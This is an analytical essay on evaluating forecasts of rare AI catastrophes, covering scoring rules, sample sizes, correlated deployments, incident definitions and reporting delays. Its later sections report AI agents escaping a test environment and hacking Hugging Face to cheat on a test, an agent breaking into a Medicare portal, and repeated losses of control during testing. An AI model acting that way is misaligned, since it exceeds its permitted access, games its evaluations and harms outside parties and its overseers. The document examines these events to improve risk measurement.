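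Far fewer questions are needed when F and G answer the same ones. Their forecasts are identical on 99% of the questions, so their scores there are identical whatever happens. Those questions contribute nearly all of the noise when F and G answer separate sets, but none in a *paired comparison*, which uses the difference between the two scores on each question. For the log score, V falls from 0.5 to about 0.000025, and the number of questions needed falls from billions to about a hundred thousand. Only the thousand or so questions below 1% affect the comparison, so a developer who could identify them in advance would not need to ask the rest.

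These numbers are a little too low because only about five of those thousand events happen, which is too few for the normal approximation behind the formula to be accurate. Allowing for that raises the totals to roughly 140,000 for the log score and 100,000 for the Brier score. These totals are for having the better score, and an 80% chance of a significantly better score at the 5% level takes about three times as many questions.

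Pairing is common practice. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark for AI forecasters, explains it with the example of a model that beats another by the same tiny amount on every question. Each model's average score may be very uncertain, but the first model is clearly better. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, quantifies the gain from pairing. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, luck moves the gap between their average Brier scores on the same N questions by less than δ/√N. MacKay also says that there is no fair way to compare scores from different tournaments when the events in them had different frequencies, which is the comparison the scorer in the thought experiment has to make.

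In this case a developer could detect G's error without comparing G to F. On 1,100 questions with true probabilities below 1%, G's answers of 1% predict 11 events, but only five or six should happen. If G were right, five or fewer events would occur about 4% of the time.

So the claim that such overestimation is undetectable is wrong for any class of event that supplies about a thousand independent questions. Larger overestimates are even easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare a forecaster who says 1% with one who says 1 in a million. If the 1-in-a-million forecast is right for a whole class of events, 300 cases in which the event doesn't occur are enough to reject the 1% forecast at the 5% level.

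Their conclusion about human extinction still holds, but for a different reason. Nobody can collect 300 independent cases in which AI might have caused human extinction, so nobody can test a forecaster's estimate against outcomes, whether it is 1 in a million or 1%.

### Counting events instead of forecasts

The comparison of F and G depended on about five events, and the number is similarly small for minor incidents. The advisor from the earlier example, which answered 2% or 17%, can be compared with one that always gave the base rate of 5%. By the same formula, the better advisor has a 95% chance of the better log score after about 220 deployments, which would contain about 11 incidents. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it would take about 110,000 deployments to see 11 incidents.

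Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, proves a related result for forecasts that give a range instead of a yes-or-no probability, such as an interval meant to contain tomorrow's electricity price 99% of the time. When the outcome falls inside both forecasters' intervals, the difference between their scores is known in advance, so only misses help show which forecaster is better. As misses become rarer, the number of observations needed grows in proportion to their rarity, but the number of misses needed stays about the same. A comparison using ten thousand forecasts at the 99% level therefore depends on little more than a hundred misses.

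In earthquake forecasting, events can accumulate slowly. Serafini and colleagues examined whether a scorer could rank two forecasts, one giving each patch of ground, or bin, a 1 in 1,000 chance of an earthquake and the other giving it a third of that chance. With 10,000 bins, the higher forecast predicts 10 earthquakes and the lower about 3.3. They declared a winner only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the expected difference in score lay on one side of zero. Under the Brier score, the higher forecast wins if more than 12 earthquakes occur, the lower one wins if fewer than two do, and any number from two to 12 is a draw.

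Most comparisons are inconclusive. If the higher forecast is exactly right, the result is inconclusive 79% of the time under the Brier score and 70% under the log score. If the lower forecast is right, it is inconclusive about 85% of the time under both. The comparison almost never favors the wrong forecast. In trials with 2,000, 5,000 and 20,000 bins, more data produced more conclusive results, as expected, but the improvement was slow. By the same method, 20,000 bins would identify a correct higher forecast only about 36% of the time under the Brier score and 53% under the log score.

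Part of this difficulty arises because the test is cautious and allows for neither forecast being right. If a scorer knew that one of the two was exactly right, they could do much better on the same 10,000 bins with a simple rule of choosing the higher forecast if seven or more earthquakes occur and the lower one otherwise. That rule would be wrong 13% of the time when the higher forecast is true and 5% of the time when the lower one is. Advisors' estimates are seldom exactly right, so the cautious test seems closer to what a developer would face.

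Similar forecasters are hard to tell apart even when events are common. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark that scores AI agents against prediction markets, simulated small advantages over the market consensus and calculated that an 80% chance of detecting them would require between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions. These numbers are large because the advantage, d in the formula above, is small. Halving it roughly quadruples the number of questions needed.

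Serafini and colleagues recommend checking, before any outcomes arrive, whether the expected amount of data could distinguish the forecasts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for this check when language models answer the same questions. For catastrophe estimates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, a developer could do the check in a minute and learn that 1,000 deployments are far too few to distinguish them.

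### Deployments that fail together

All of these numbers depend on the assumption that cases are independent. Serafini and colleagues state that this is false for earthquakes, which cluster in space and time. *ForecastBench* also assumes independence and acknowledges that correlated questions could make its results look more certain than they are, though it suggests that the variety of its topics lessens this concern. An advisor's questions about AI deployments are much less varied. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that statistical safety arguments are sensitive to assumptions of independence and stationarity (that the risk stays the same over time).

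Suppose the 1,000 deployments used ten models, with 100 deployments each. If a dangerous flaw in a model would appear in every deployment of that model, there have been only ten trials. The exact version of the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 26% instead of 0.3%.

Usually the dependence is partial. When cases come in groups of m, and any two cases in a group have correlation ρ, a standard approximation for the effective number of cases is

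n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

When deployments come in groups of 100 that share a model, a correlation of 0.1 within each group makes 1,000 deployments only as informative as about 92 independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.01 halves the effective sample. For rare events, 0.01 is a strong connection, because at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 it means that once one deployment has ended in catastrophe, the risk for another on the same model is about 1%, a hundred times the usual figure.

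When deployments share a safeguard, even a long record without catastrophes can do little to distinguish a good advisor from a bad one. Suppose 1,000 deployments rely on the same monitoring system, which has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does, each deployment has a 1% chance of catastrophe, and otherwise there is no risk. Before anyone knows about the flaw, the risk for any one deployment is 1 in 10,000, so an advisor who gives that figure is exactly right. But the chance of seeing no catastrophes is 99%, and it would still be 99% over 30,000 deployments, compared with only 5% if the deployments were independent. A rival who put the chance of a flaw at 10%, and so the risk at 1 in 1,000, would have given a 90% chance of no catastrophes. The record hardly favours either advisor because it covers only one monitoring system, however many deployments it includes.

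The 1,000 deployments without an incident are still good evidence that this particular safeguard lacks the flaw described, since they would almost certainly have exposed it. That can reassure someone planning deployment 1,001 with the same monitoring system and similar users. But the record is weak evidence about next year's monitoring system, or about how well the advisor will judge it. And if the flaw matters only after an attacker publishes a way to exploit it, earlier deployments have not tested the safeguard at all.

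Adding a second safeguard helps less than you would expect from multiplying the two miss rates. Littlewood and Strigini discuss having separate teams write programs for the same task, in the hope that the programs will fail on different inputs. In experiments this improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the failures had been independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Suppose two safeguards each miss 1% of attacks. If the misses were independent, both would miss 1 attack in 10,000. But if a tenth of the attacks are hard, and each safeguard independently misses 10% of those and none of the others, both will miss 1 in 1,000. An advisor that multiplied the two miss rates would underestimate the chance of both missing by a factor of ten.

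Minor incidents also cluster. If 30 of the 50 incidents came from one faulty update, the record arguably contains 21 separate events, and a scorer who counts 50 will be too confident about which advisor is better.

Statisticians can try to estimate the dependence from the record. Serafini and colleagues suggest the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares two forecasters' average scores while allowing for correlation between successive differences. Coelho shows that when interval forecasts have few misses, the score difference mostly reflects how wide the two intervals are, so the test tends to favour the less cautious forecaster regardless of which is better. Coelho also tried the test on 250-day stretches of market-risk forecasts for seven stock indices. When the test significantly favoured the less cautious model, the remaining days contradicted the result 18.4% of the time, compared with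 6.9% when it favoured the more cautious model.

The extreme case is a record without catastrophes, where the lowest estimate always scores best. If two advisors never vary their estimates, their scores differ by the same amount on every deployment. The estimated variance of that difference is zero, so a test of this kind would favor the lower estimate with unlimited confidence.

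## Can a different score give catastrophes more weight?

When the record contains no catastrophes, the advisor who gave the lowest estimate scores best. One response is to give catastrophes more weight in the score, most simply by waiting for a disaster and then asking who predicted it.

People often judge forecasters only after a catastrophe. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the case as an example of evaluating forecasts only after a catastrophe, which makes it worthwhile to always predict one. An advisor that gave every deployment a 100% chance of catastrophe would have a perfect score on the deployments that ended in one.

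They demonstrated the problem by simulating 10,000 outcomes, each partly predictable and partly noise. One forecaster knew the predictable part exactly, another always gave the long-run average, and an "extremist" added 2.5 standard deviations to the first forecaster's number. The table shows their mean squared errors, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
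|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always gives the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster but looks like the best on the cases people remember. This effect goes away when outcomes are predictable enough, but AI catastrophes presumably aren't. The effect also appeared in real forecasts of US inflation. When Lerch and colleagues scored only the quarters with the highest inflation, all four of their models seemed to forecast inflation more accurately a year ahead than for the current quarter.

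Selecting cases by the forecasts doesn't solve the problem either, because forecasters can then influence which cases are scored. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency with a cheap automated rainfall system and a costlier one, whose maintainers say it is better at predicting heavy rain and who see the automated forecast before issuing their own. If the agency scores only the hours when either system forecast at least 20 mm, the maintainers can forecast exactly 20 mm whenever they expect that to beat the automated forecast. If it scores only the hours when the automated system forecast at least 20 mm, that system's developers can keep its forecasts at or below 19.9 mm so that no hours are scored. Similarly, if an AI developer reviewed only the deployments its advisor had flagged as dangerous, the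 advisor could avoid review by not flagging any.

### Multiplying the penalty when disaster strikes

A milder approach keeps every case but multiplies the penalty by some weight w if the catastrophe happens. With a true probability q and a forecast f, the expected Brier score becomes

wq(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f².

This is lowest when wq(1 − f) = (1 − q)f, so the best report is

f = wq / (wq + 1 − q).

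The log score leads to the same answer. If disasters get 1,000 times the weight (w = 1,000), an advisor that believes the risk is 1 in 1,000 (q = 0.001) should report about 50%. Lerch and colleagues cite a general proof that multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper. As w grows without bound, the weighted score approaches scoring only the disasters, and the best report is 100% for any possible disaster.

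The formula multiplies the odds of the event by w. The developer can therefore ask for the honest probability, convert it with the formula, and apply the weighted score to the converted number. An honest answer is then optimal again, because the conversion replaces the exaggeration that the advisor would otherwise have added. With a true risk of 1 in 1,000 and w set to 1,000, a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate both worsen the expected score by about 0.34 per question. An answer of "never" worsens it by 0.50, and 1 in 400 by only 0.09. The converted score is an improvement in this respect, because "never" scored better than 1 in 400 under the ordinary Brier score.

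### Stakes set in advance

A developer can also weight whole questions, for example by counting a question about a power grid 100 times as much as one about a mistaken refund. This multiplies the expected score for each question by a constant, so the best answer doesn't change. For this to hold, the developer has to fix the weight before the outcome is known and apply it whether or not the event happens, and the weight can't depend on the advisor's answer.

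The price is a noisier comparison. For questions with weights v, the number of equally weighted questions that would be about as informative is

(Σv)² / Σv²,

assuming the scores on all the questions are equally noisy. A record with 1,000 refund questions at weight 1 and ten grid questions at weight 100 is then worth about 40 questions.

### Scoring near the release threshold

Stakes also matter in the decision that a forecast informs. Suppose a developer delays a release whenever the estimated risk is above a threshold c. It can err by delaying a system that would have been harmless or by releasing one that causes a catastrophe. If the needless delay carries a loss of c and the missed catastrophe a loss of 1 − c, delaying has the lower expected loss exactly when the true risk is above c. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, the threshold therefore expresses a ratio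 of losses. The 0.1% threshold that Clymer and colleagues use as an example would suit a developer that considers a missed catastrophe 999 times as bad as a needless delay.

This penalty is itself a proper score, though a crude one, since it treats 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million identically when the threshold is 0.1%. The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no question is a weighted sum of these penalties over all possible thresholds. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, use this result to derive the two familiar scores. If the event happens, a forecast f was too low for every threshold above f. If it doesn't happen, f caused a false alarm at every threshold below f. Giving every threshold a weight of 2 produces

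∫ from f to 1 of 2(1 − c) dc = (1 − f)² if the event happens,

∫ from 0 to f of 2c dc = f² if it doesn't,

which is the Brier score. Replacing the 2 with 1/(c(1 − c)) turns the integrals into −ln f and −ln(1 − f), the log score.

*One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) points out that the Brier score gives a threshold of 90% as much weight as one of 5%, even for someone who only ever uses one of them. Thresholds below 0.1% get a thousandth of the total weight, so errors about catastrophes barely change the Brier score. The log score gives thresholds between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 about as much weight as those between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the same holds for each smaller tenfold range. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that the log score's total weight is infinite. Because these ranges continue without end toward zero, the penalty is infinite when an event forecast at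 0% happens.

A developer may care about neither set of thresholds. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, derive versions of both scores that cover only a chosen range of thresholds. The scorer moves any forecast outside the range to the nearest end and then scores it almost as usual. They tested these versions on models that predict breast cancer. Doctors may prescribe tamoxifen to women at high risk, but guidelines put the threshold at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. A model tuned to a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score of the four they compared, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. When they scored only the thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, it came first, with 0.000545 against 0.000662. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes a version for clinical models in which the weight can vary across thresholds instead of dropping abruptly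 to zero outside a range.

These restricted scores are proper but not strictly proper. With a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, an estimate of 1 in a million scores the same as an estimate of 1 in 10,000. This seems fine for a single release, since both estimates lead to the same decision. It works less well for a developer planning 10,000 deployments, who should expect about one catastrophe if the higher estimate is right and 0.01 if the lower one is.

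Loveday and colleagues prefer to compare forecasters at each threshold by plotting their average penalties against the threshold (a Murphy diagram). If one forecaster's curve is lower everywhere, that forecaster is better under every proper score. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on which proper score is used. In their data on thunderstorms near Australia, forecasts that meteorologists had adjusted by hand matched or beat the automated ones at most thresholds but did worse between 22% and 29%. A developer whose threshold was in that range would have been better off with the automated forecasts.

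### Scoring how bad the harm is

A yes-or-no question about catastrophe also throws away information, because a $50 million accident and a quiet year both resolve as "no". An advisor can instead give a probability distribution over the size of the harm. The usual score for such a forecast is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the harm is at most z, y is the harm that occurred, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. For each z, the expression inside the integral is a Brier score, so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "Will the damage exceed z?" If an accident causes $50 million in damage, the answer is yes for $1 million and $10 million, and no for $1 billion.

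To emphasise severe harm, a developer can multiply the expression inside the integral by a weight that depends on z, for instance by counting only levels above $100 million. This threshold-weighted CRPS stays proper because the weight does not depend on the outcome. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a version that counted only the top 5% of levels restored the correct ranking of the forecasters. The best forecaster scored 0.018, the one who always gave the long-run distribution scored 0.019, and the extremist scored 0.575.

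The scale used to measure harm also determines how much weight each range of harm gets. If harm is measured in dollars, the levels from $100 million to $1 billion get 100 times the weight of those from $1 million to $10 million. On a logarithmic scale, the two ranges get equal weight.

However, weighting the tail does little to reduce the number of outcomes needed. Lerch and colleagues explain this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test between them compares the probability of all the data under each forecast, which is nearly the same as comparing their ordinary log scores. In their simulations, tests based on tail-weighted scores did not consistently beat tests based on unweighted ones, even in a setting designed to favour the weighted scores.

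### When more capable models score worse

The choice of score can nonetheless change which advisor looks best. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave language models reports on simulated FreeCiv games paused partway through and asked what would happen later. For each quantity, they asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether the Romans' treasury would be larger at turn 180 than at turn 60, and scored the answers with the Brier score. They also asked for a forecast of the quantity itself, given as five percentiles from the 10th to the 90th, and scored it with the CRPS.

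They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' accuracy and their general capability, measured by an index that combines many standard benchmarks. A positive number means more capable models forecast better. The correlation was +0.45 on the yes-or-no questions. Under the CRPS, it was +0.67 at the shortest horizon but −0.42 (95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.02) at the longest.

The question format doesn't explain the reversal. Merrill and colleagues converted the percentile forecasts into yes-or-no probabilities for treasury, territory, population and number of cities, the four quantities that often decline in these games. The same forecasts gave a correlation of +0.50 under the Brier score and −0.51 under the CRPS.

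To find the cause, they simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health intervention reversed the trend. The models received the first 60 days as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. For comparison, they also simulated series that grew in a straight line and then dropped suddenly. The table gives these results alongside those from the games and real data.

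| Series | Score | Models | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games, yes-or-no questions | Brier | 27 | +0.45 |
| Games, longest horizon | CRPS | 28 | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | CRPS | 27 | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a drop | CRPS | 30 | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | CRPS | 30 | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, 36 months ahead | CRPS | 30 | −0.67 |
| 12 episodes of hyperinflation | CRPS | 30 | −0.59 |
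| US measles, 20 weeks ahead | CRPS | 28 | −0.41 |
| Recent US influenza | CRPS | 27 | +0.14 |
| Influenza, 1919–1951 | CRPS | 7 | +0.22 |

Capable models did better on the straight-line series, so a crash alone was not enough to make them worse. The problem seems to occur only when accelerating growth stops, though Merrill and colleagues did not test accelerating growth that continues. They chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because they knew the trend had broken, so we can't tell from those results how often such failures happen. The measles data are more convincing because they cover every usable season from 1928 to 1962, whether or not the outbreak was severe, for a total of 1,339 state-level series.

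Neither influenza correlation is distinguishable from zero. Merrill and colleagues had named accelerating growth as the trigger before testing either disease, and they argue that influenza did not grow explosively enough to produce the effect. The influenza results fit that explanation, but the older data cover only seven models, so they could hardly have contradicted it.

The more capable models detected the growth and extended it further, raising their 90th percentiles while barely changing their 10th percentiles. When the growth stopped, the 90th percentile was far above the outcome, and the CRPS penalises that distance. Scoring a yes-or-no question about whether the outcome exceeds an ordinary level doesn't, because a forecast that is ten times too high and one that is a million times too high can both give "yes" the same probability. In one case, forecasting Brazilian prices during the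 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, wrote that currency reform could stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

Knowing the history didn't reliably help the models. When Merrill and colleagues told them which country's COVID-19 cases they were looking at, the correlation went from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the country made no difference for hyperinflation, even though four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked directly about the 12 episodes. An advisor's ability to describe past disasters is therefore weak evidence that it takes them into account when it gives probabilities.

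The experiments on epidemics, prices and other time series ran most models that can reason at length on their lowest reasoning setting, which might have handicapped the best ones. The games did not have this restriction, and among the 11 models that reasoned by default in them, the correlation at the longest horizon was −0.56, though with so few models this is not statistically significant. Merrill and colleagues also turned on extended reasoning for three of the strongest models on 300 measles series, and the long-range correlation changed by less than 0.03. The low setting probably doesn't explain the correlation, but they have not rerun the full set.

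The effect also depends on training. In a separate test with four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, both increasing the model's size and adding the training that turns a raw model into an assistant made forecasts of the simulated epidemics worse. This training increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of the series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one.

These results don't quite mean that a developer should distrust capable advisors on catastrophes, because the models erred by exaggerating growth. In the games, only 61% of outcomes on average fell below the models' 90th percentiles, when 90% should have. The more capable models came closer to 90%, so their upper tails were better by that measure. They scored worse under the CRPS because they overshot so much in ordinary cases, and a developer who mainly fears underestimating a disaster might still prefer them.

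For measles, Merrill and colleagues calculated Brier scores at nine levels, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes, and capable models did better at every one. The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all levels, so these models' worse CRPS must have come mostly from levels above the 90th percentile, which few outcomes reached. A record of yes-or-no questions about ordinary levels of harm could miss a serious error about extreme ones in the same way.

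### Checking the tail separately

A single score mixes calibration with discrimination, and an advisor can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated about extremes. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, test the extremes on their own. For a chosen level of harm, *tail calibration* requires two things:

- Outcomes exceed the level as often as the forecasts said they would, on average.
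- When outcomes do exceed it, their sizes are spread as the forecasts implied. For example, a tenth of them should fall in the top tenth of the range that the forecasts gave for outcomes above that level.

An advisor could meet the first requirement by predicting the right number of serious accidents and fail the second by expecting all of them to be mild.

Wessel and colleagues trained three kinds of model to forecast wind speeds at 124 UK weather stations. None was calibrated for winds above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the strongest 2.5%. The simplest model looked well calibrated overall, but it gave very strong winds too low a probability. Training it with a penalty for poor tail calibration reduced the error in the tail by 65%, but its overall calibration error rose by 187% and its CRPS worsened by about 5%. The overall calibration error had been small to begin with, so the forecasts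 still looked reasonable after the 187% rise. Training with extra weight on the tail of the CRPS was a milder compromise, with a 45% improvement in the tail and a 14% deterioration overall.

So an advisor tuned for severe harms may have a slightly worse record on common ones, and a developer who chose advisors only by their record on minor incidents could reject it. But the wind forecasters had many strong winds to learn from. A record with no catastrophes can barely test whether an estimate as low as 1 in 10,000 meets the first requirement, and it contains no cases for testing the second.

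### Every proper score prefers the optimist on an empty record

The threshold view of scoring shows why the developer can't avoid this problem by changing the weights on the thresholds. If a catastrophe doesn't happen, the only possible errors in a forecast f are false alarms at thresholds below f. Raising f can add false alarms but never remove one, so a higher forecast can't get a better score. If no deployment ends in catastrophe, an advisor whose estimates are lower on every deployment therefore scores at least as well as its rivals.

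Giving catastrophe questions more weight doesn't change which advisor scores best on them. Weighting them 1,000 times as heavily multiplies every advisor's penalty by 1,000, so if no catastrophe has happened, the most optimistic advisor still has the lowest penalty.

Forecasts of severity have the same problem above the largest harm on record. Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution in which extreme values were fairly common, then compared a forecast that was half right about those extremes with one that made them much too rare. As they moved the score's weight further into the tail, their tests favored the better forecast less and less often, and tests based on the threshold-weighted CRPS increasingly favored the worse one. Once no outcome lay beyond the threshold, the score depended only on how much probability each forecast had put there, and the forecast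 that had put less there scored better.

With a better score, a developer can decide in advance how heavily to penalize each kind of error about a catastrophe. But the developer still needs outcomes to find out which advisor made the error, and changing the score doesn't add any.

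## When is the outcome known, and which outcomes are never seen?

The earlier examples started from a list showing which of 1,000 deployments ended in an incident. Whoever compiles that list has to define *incident*, decide how long to wait before recording a "no", and decide what to record when the advisor's own warning stopped the deployment.

### One cyberattack, two answers

In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the incident definitions in use and found that they differ on *near misses*, in which harm almost happened. The table covers four of them. SB 53 is California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, and the OECD is an intergovernmental organisation whose definition many others borrow.

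| Definition | Near misses | Harm that counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Included | Alleged harm to people, property or the environment |
| OECD "AI incident" | Excluded | Injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, harm to property, communities or the environment |
| EU AI Act "serious incident" | Excluded | Similar to the OECD's list, but harm to health or property must be serious, and disruption serious and irreversible |
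| SB 53 "critical safety incident" | Mostly excluded | Death or injury after tampering with a model or losing control of it, or harm from a catastrophic risk |

The exception in SB 53 is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

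A definition that includes near misses needs a rule for recognising them. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) count an event as a near miss only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. A robot's dangerous movement is a near miss if a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because then a built-in safeguard prevented the harm.

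In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The OECD's automated news monitor classifies the attack as an AI incident because it disrupted critical infrastructure (OECD, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, 2026), though the OECD says the monitor's output doesn't represent its official views. But California said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). An advisor that had given an 80% chance of an incident would get a Brier score of 0.04 if the monitor's label decided the outcome and 0.64 if California's threshold did.

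The choice of definition also changes the base rate. The AI Incident Database shows 100 incidents labelled for whether harm occurred, of which 41 caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. If the 50 minor incidents among the 1,000 deployments had the same mix, about 20 to 42 of them would count under a definition that requires harm, depending on how many of the unclear cases were harmful. The base rate would then be between 2% and 4%, and an advisor that was calibrated at 5% would look too pessimistic.

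A scorer could avoid some of these judgments by resolving each question by whether a public database lists the event. But Atherton and McGregor say that their database records public allegations without independently judging every claim, so the forecast would partly be about whether an event gets publicity. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes using one language model to filter out irrelevant events and a larger one to decide which of the rest are incidents. If the advisor is also a language model, it might misread an event the same way the monitor does and get credit for the mistake.

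Legal definitions can change before a question resolves. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it after the attack. A question about "critical safety incidents" should therefore specify which version of the law applies.

### How a breach becomes a recorded outcome

Even an event that clearly meets the definition may take months to enter the record. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent doing research on medical spending hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The last date in the table comes from SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*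 (2026).

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
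| 24 September | SBS News reports the breach | 97 |

A "yes" can be final as soon as there is solid evidence of an incident, but a "no" usually means that nobody has found one yet. Suppose a question had asked whether an OpenAI agent would break into a government system by 30 June. A scorer would have recorded a "no" on 1 July, and would still have done so after waiting another two months for late discoveries. OpenAI later found the breach in a retrospective review of what it described as billions of agent runs, and without that review the answer might have stayed "no" permanently.

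An incident's recorded date can also affect whether it counts toward a forecast. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* lists the breach under 18 June because it was still the 18th in the United States, a difference that would matter for a question that closed that night. When the date of an event is unknown, Atherton and McGregor use the date of the first harm, then that of a filing or first report, and finally that of publication, which could move the incident into a later forecast window.

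The broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests. During those days, people knew about the attack but not that OpenAI's agents were behind it, so a question about AI incidents could not yet be resolved.

Finding the cause can take longer still. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public incident records usually lack an agent's activity logs and written reasoning, because these are sensitive and reporting is voluntary. If an agent sends a customer's data to a stranger, the cause could be a malicious web page, poor filtering of the agent's inputs, or a misunderstanding by the agent. An advisor that predicted the misunderstanding deserves credit only in the last case, and outsiders may never find out which it was. More data doesn't always settle the cause.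 When an update made one of OpenAI's models excessively flattering in 2025, the company could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined to cause it.

### Incidents that never reach the scorer

Some incidents are never recorded. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. If the same share applied to the 50 minor incidents in the running example, a scorer who relied only on automated alerts might learn of 31. An advisor that correctly predicted a 5% rate would then appear to have overestimated it by about 60%. Harms spread thinly over many people may be even harder for monitors to detect, since no single interaction looks unusual.

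Other incidents are known only to the developer. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the attorney general's office, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents (Radar Digital, *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests*, 2026). The two counts may not cover exactly the same kind of event, but if they do, an outside scorer would see only about a third of the cases.

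If the true probability of an incident is q and only a share s of incidents becomes known, a forecast of sq has the best expected score. For example, if a third of incidents are disclosed, an advisor that believes the risk is 5% would do best by answering 1.7%. Training an advisor on public records could therefore teach it to predict which incidents become public. Such training would also make a developer that monitors carefully and publishes everything look more dangerous than one that does neither.

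Changes in news coverage have a similar effect. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracked 14 themes and found that coverage rose for some, declined for others and came and went for the rest. A falling count could mean fewer incidents or less interest from journalists.

Reporting laws should reduce the delays, though perhaps by less than their deadlines suggest. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU AI Act's rules require a report within 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the 15 days under SB 53 begin when the developer discovers the incident, so the deadline does not limit the time before discovery. If OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 12 August, that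 time was 54 days, and SB 53, had it applied, would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before the company's email.

SB 53 also exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From 2027, the state will publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. An outside scorer could learn roughly how many critical incidents there were, but probably not which system caused them, and so could not resolve a question about a particular deployment. An advisor's track record on such questions would have to come from the developer or the regulator.

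### Scoring before the window closes

Scoring early creates a bias even if everyone learns of each incident immediately. A question about the next twelve months resolves "yes" on the day an incident happens but can't resolve "no" until the twelve months are over.

Suppose a developer releases all 1,000 systems on the same day and 50 incidents occur, spread evenly over the year. After three months, about 12 questions have resolved, all as "yes". If the scorer counts only those, an advisor that always answers 100% has a perfect record. If the scorer instead treats the open questions as "no", the incident rate is about 1.25%, and low forecasts score best. The table gives the total log scores for an advisor that always said 5% and one that always said 1.25%.

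| Advisor's answer | After 3 months, open questions counted as "no" | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 199 |
| 1.25% | 67 | 231 |

The second advisor leads at month three and loses by the end of the year, although neither has changed its forecasts.

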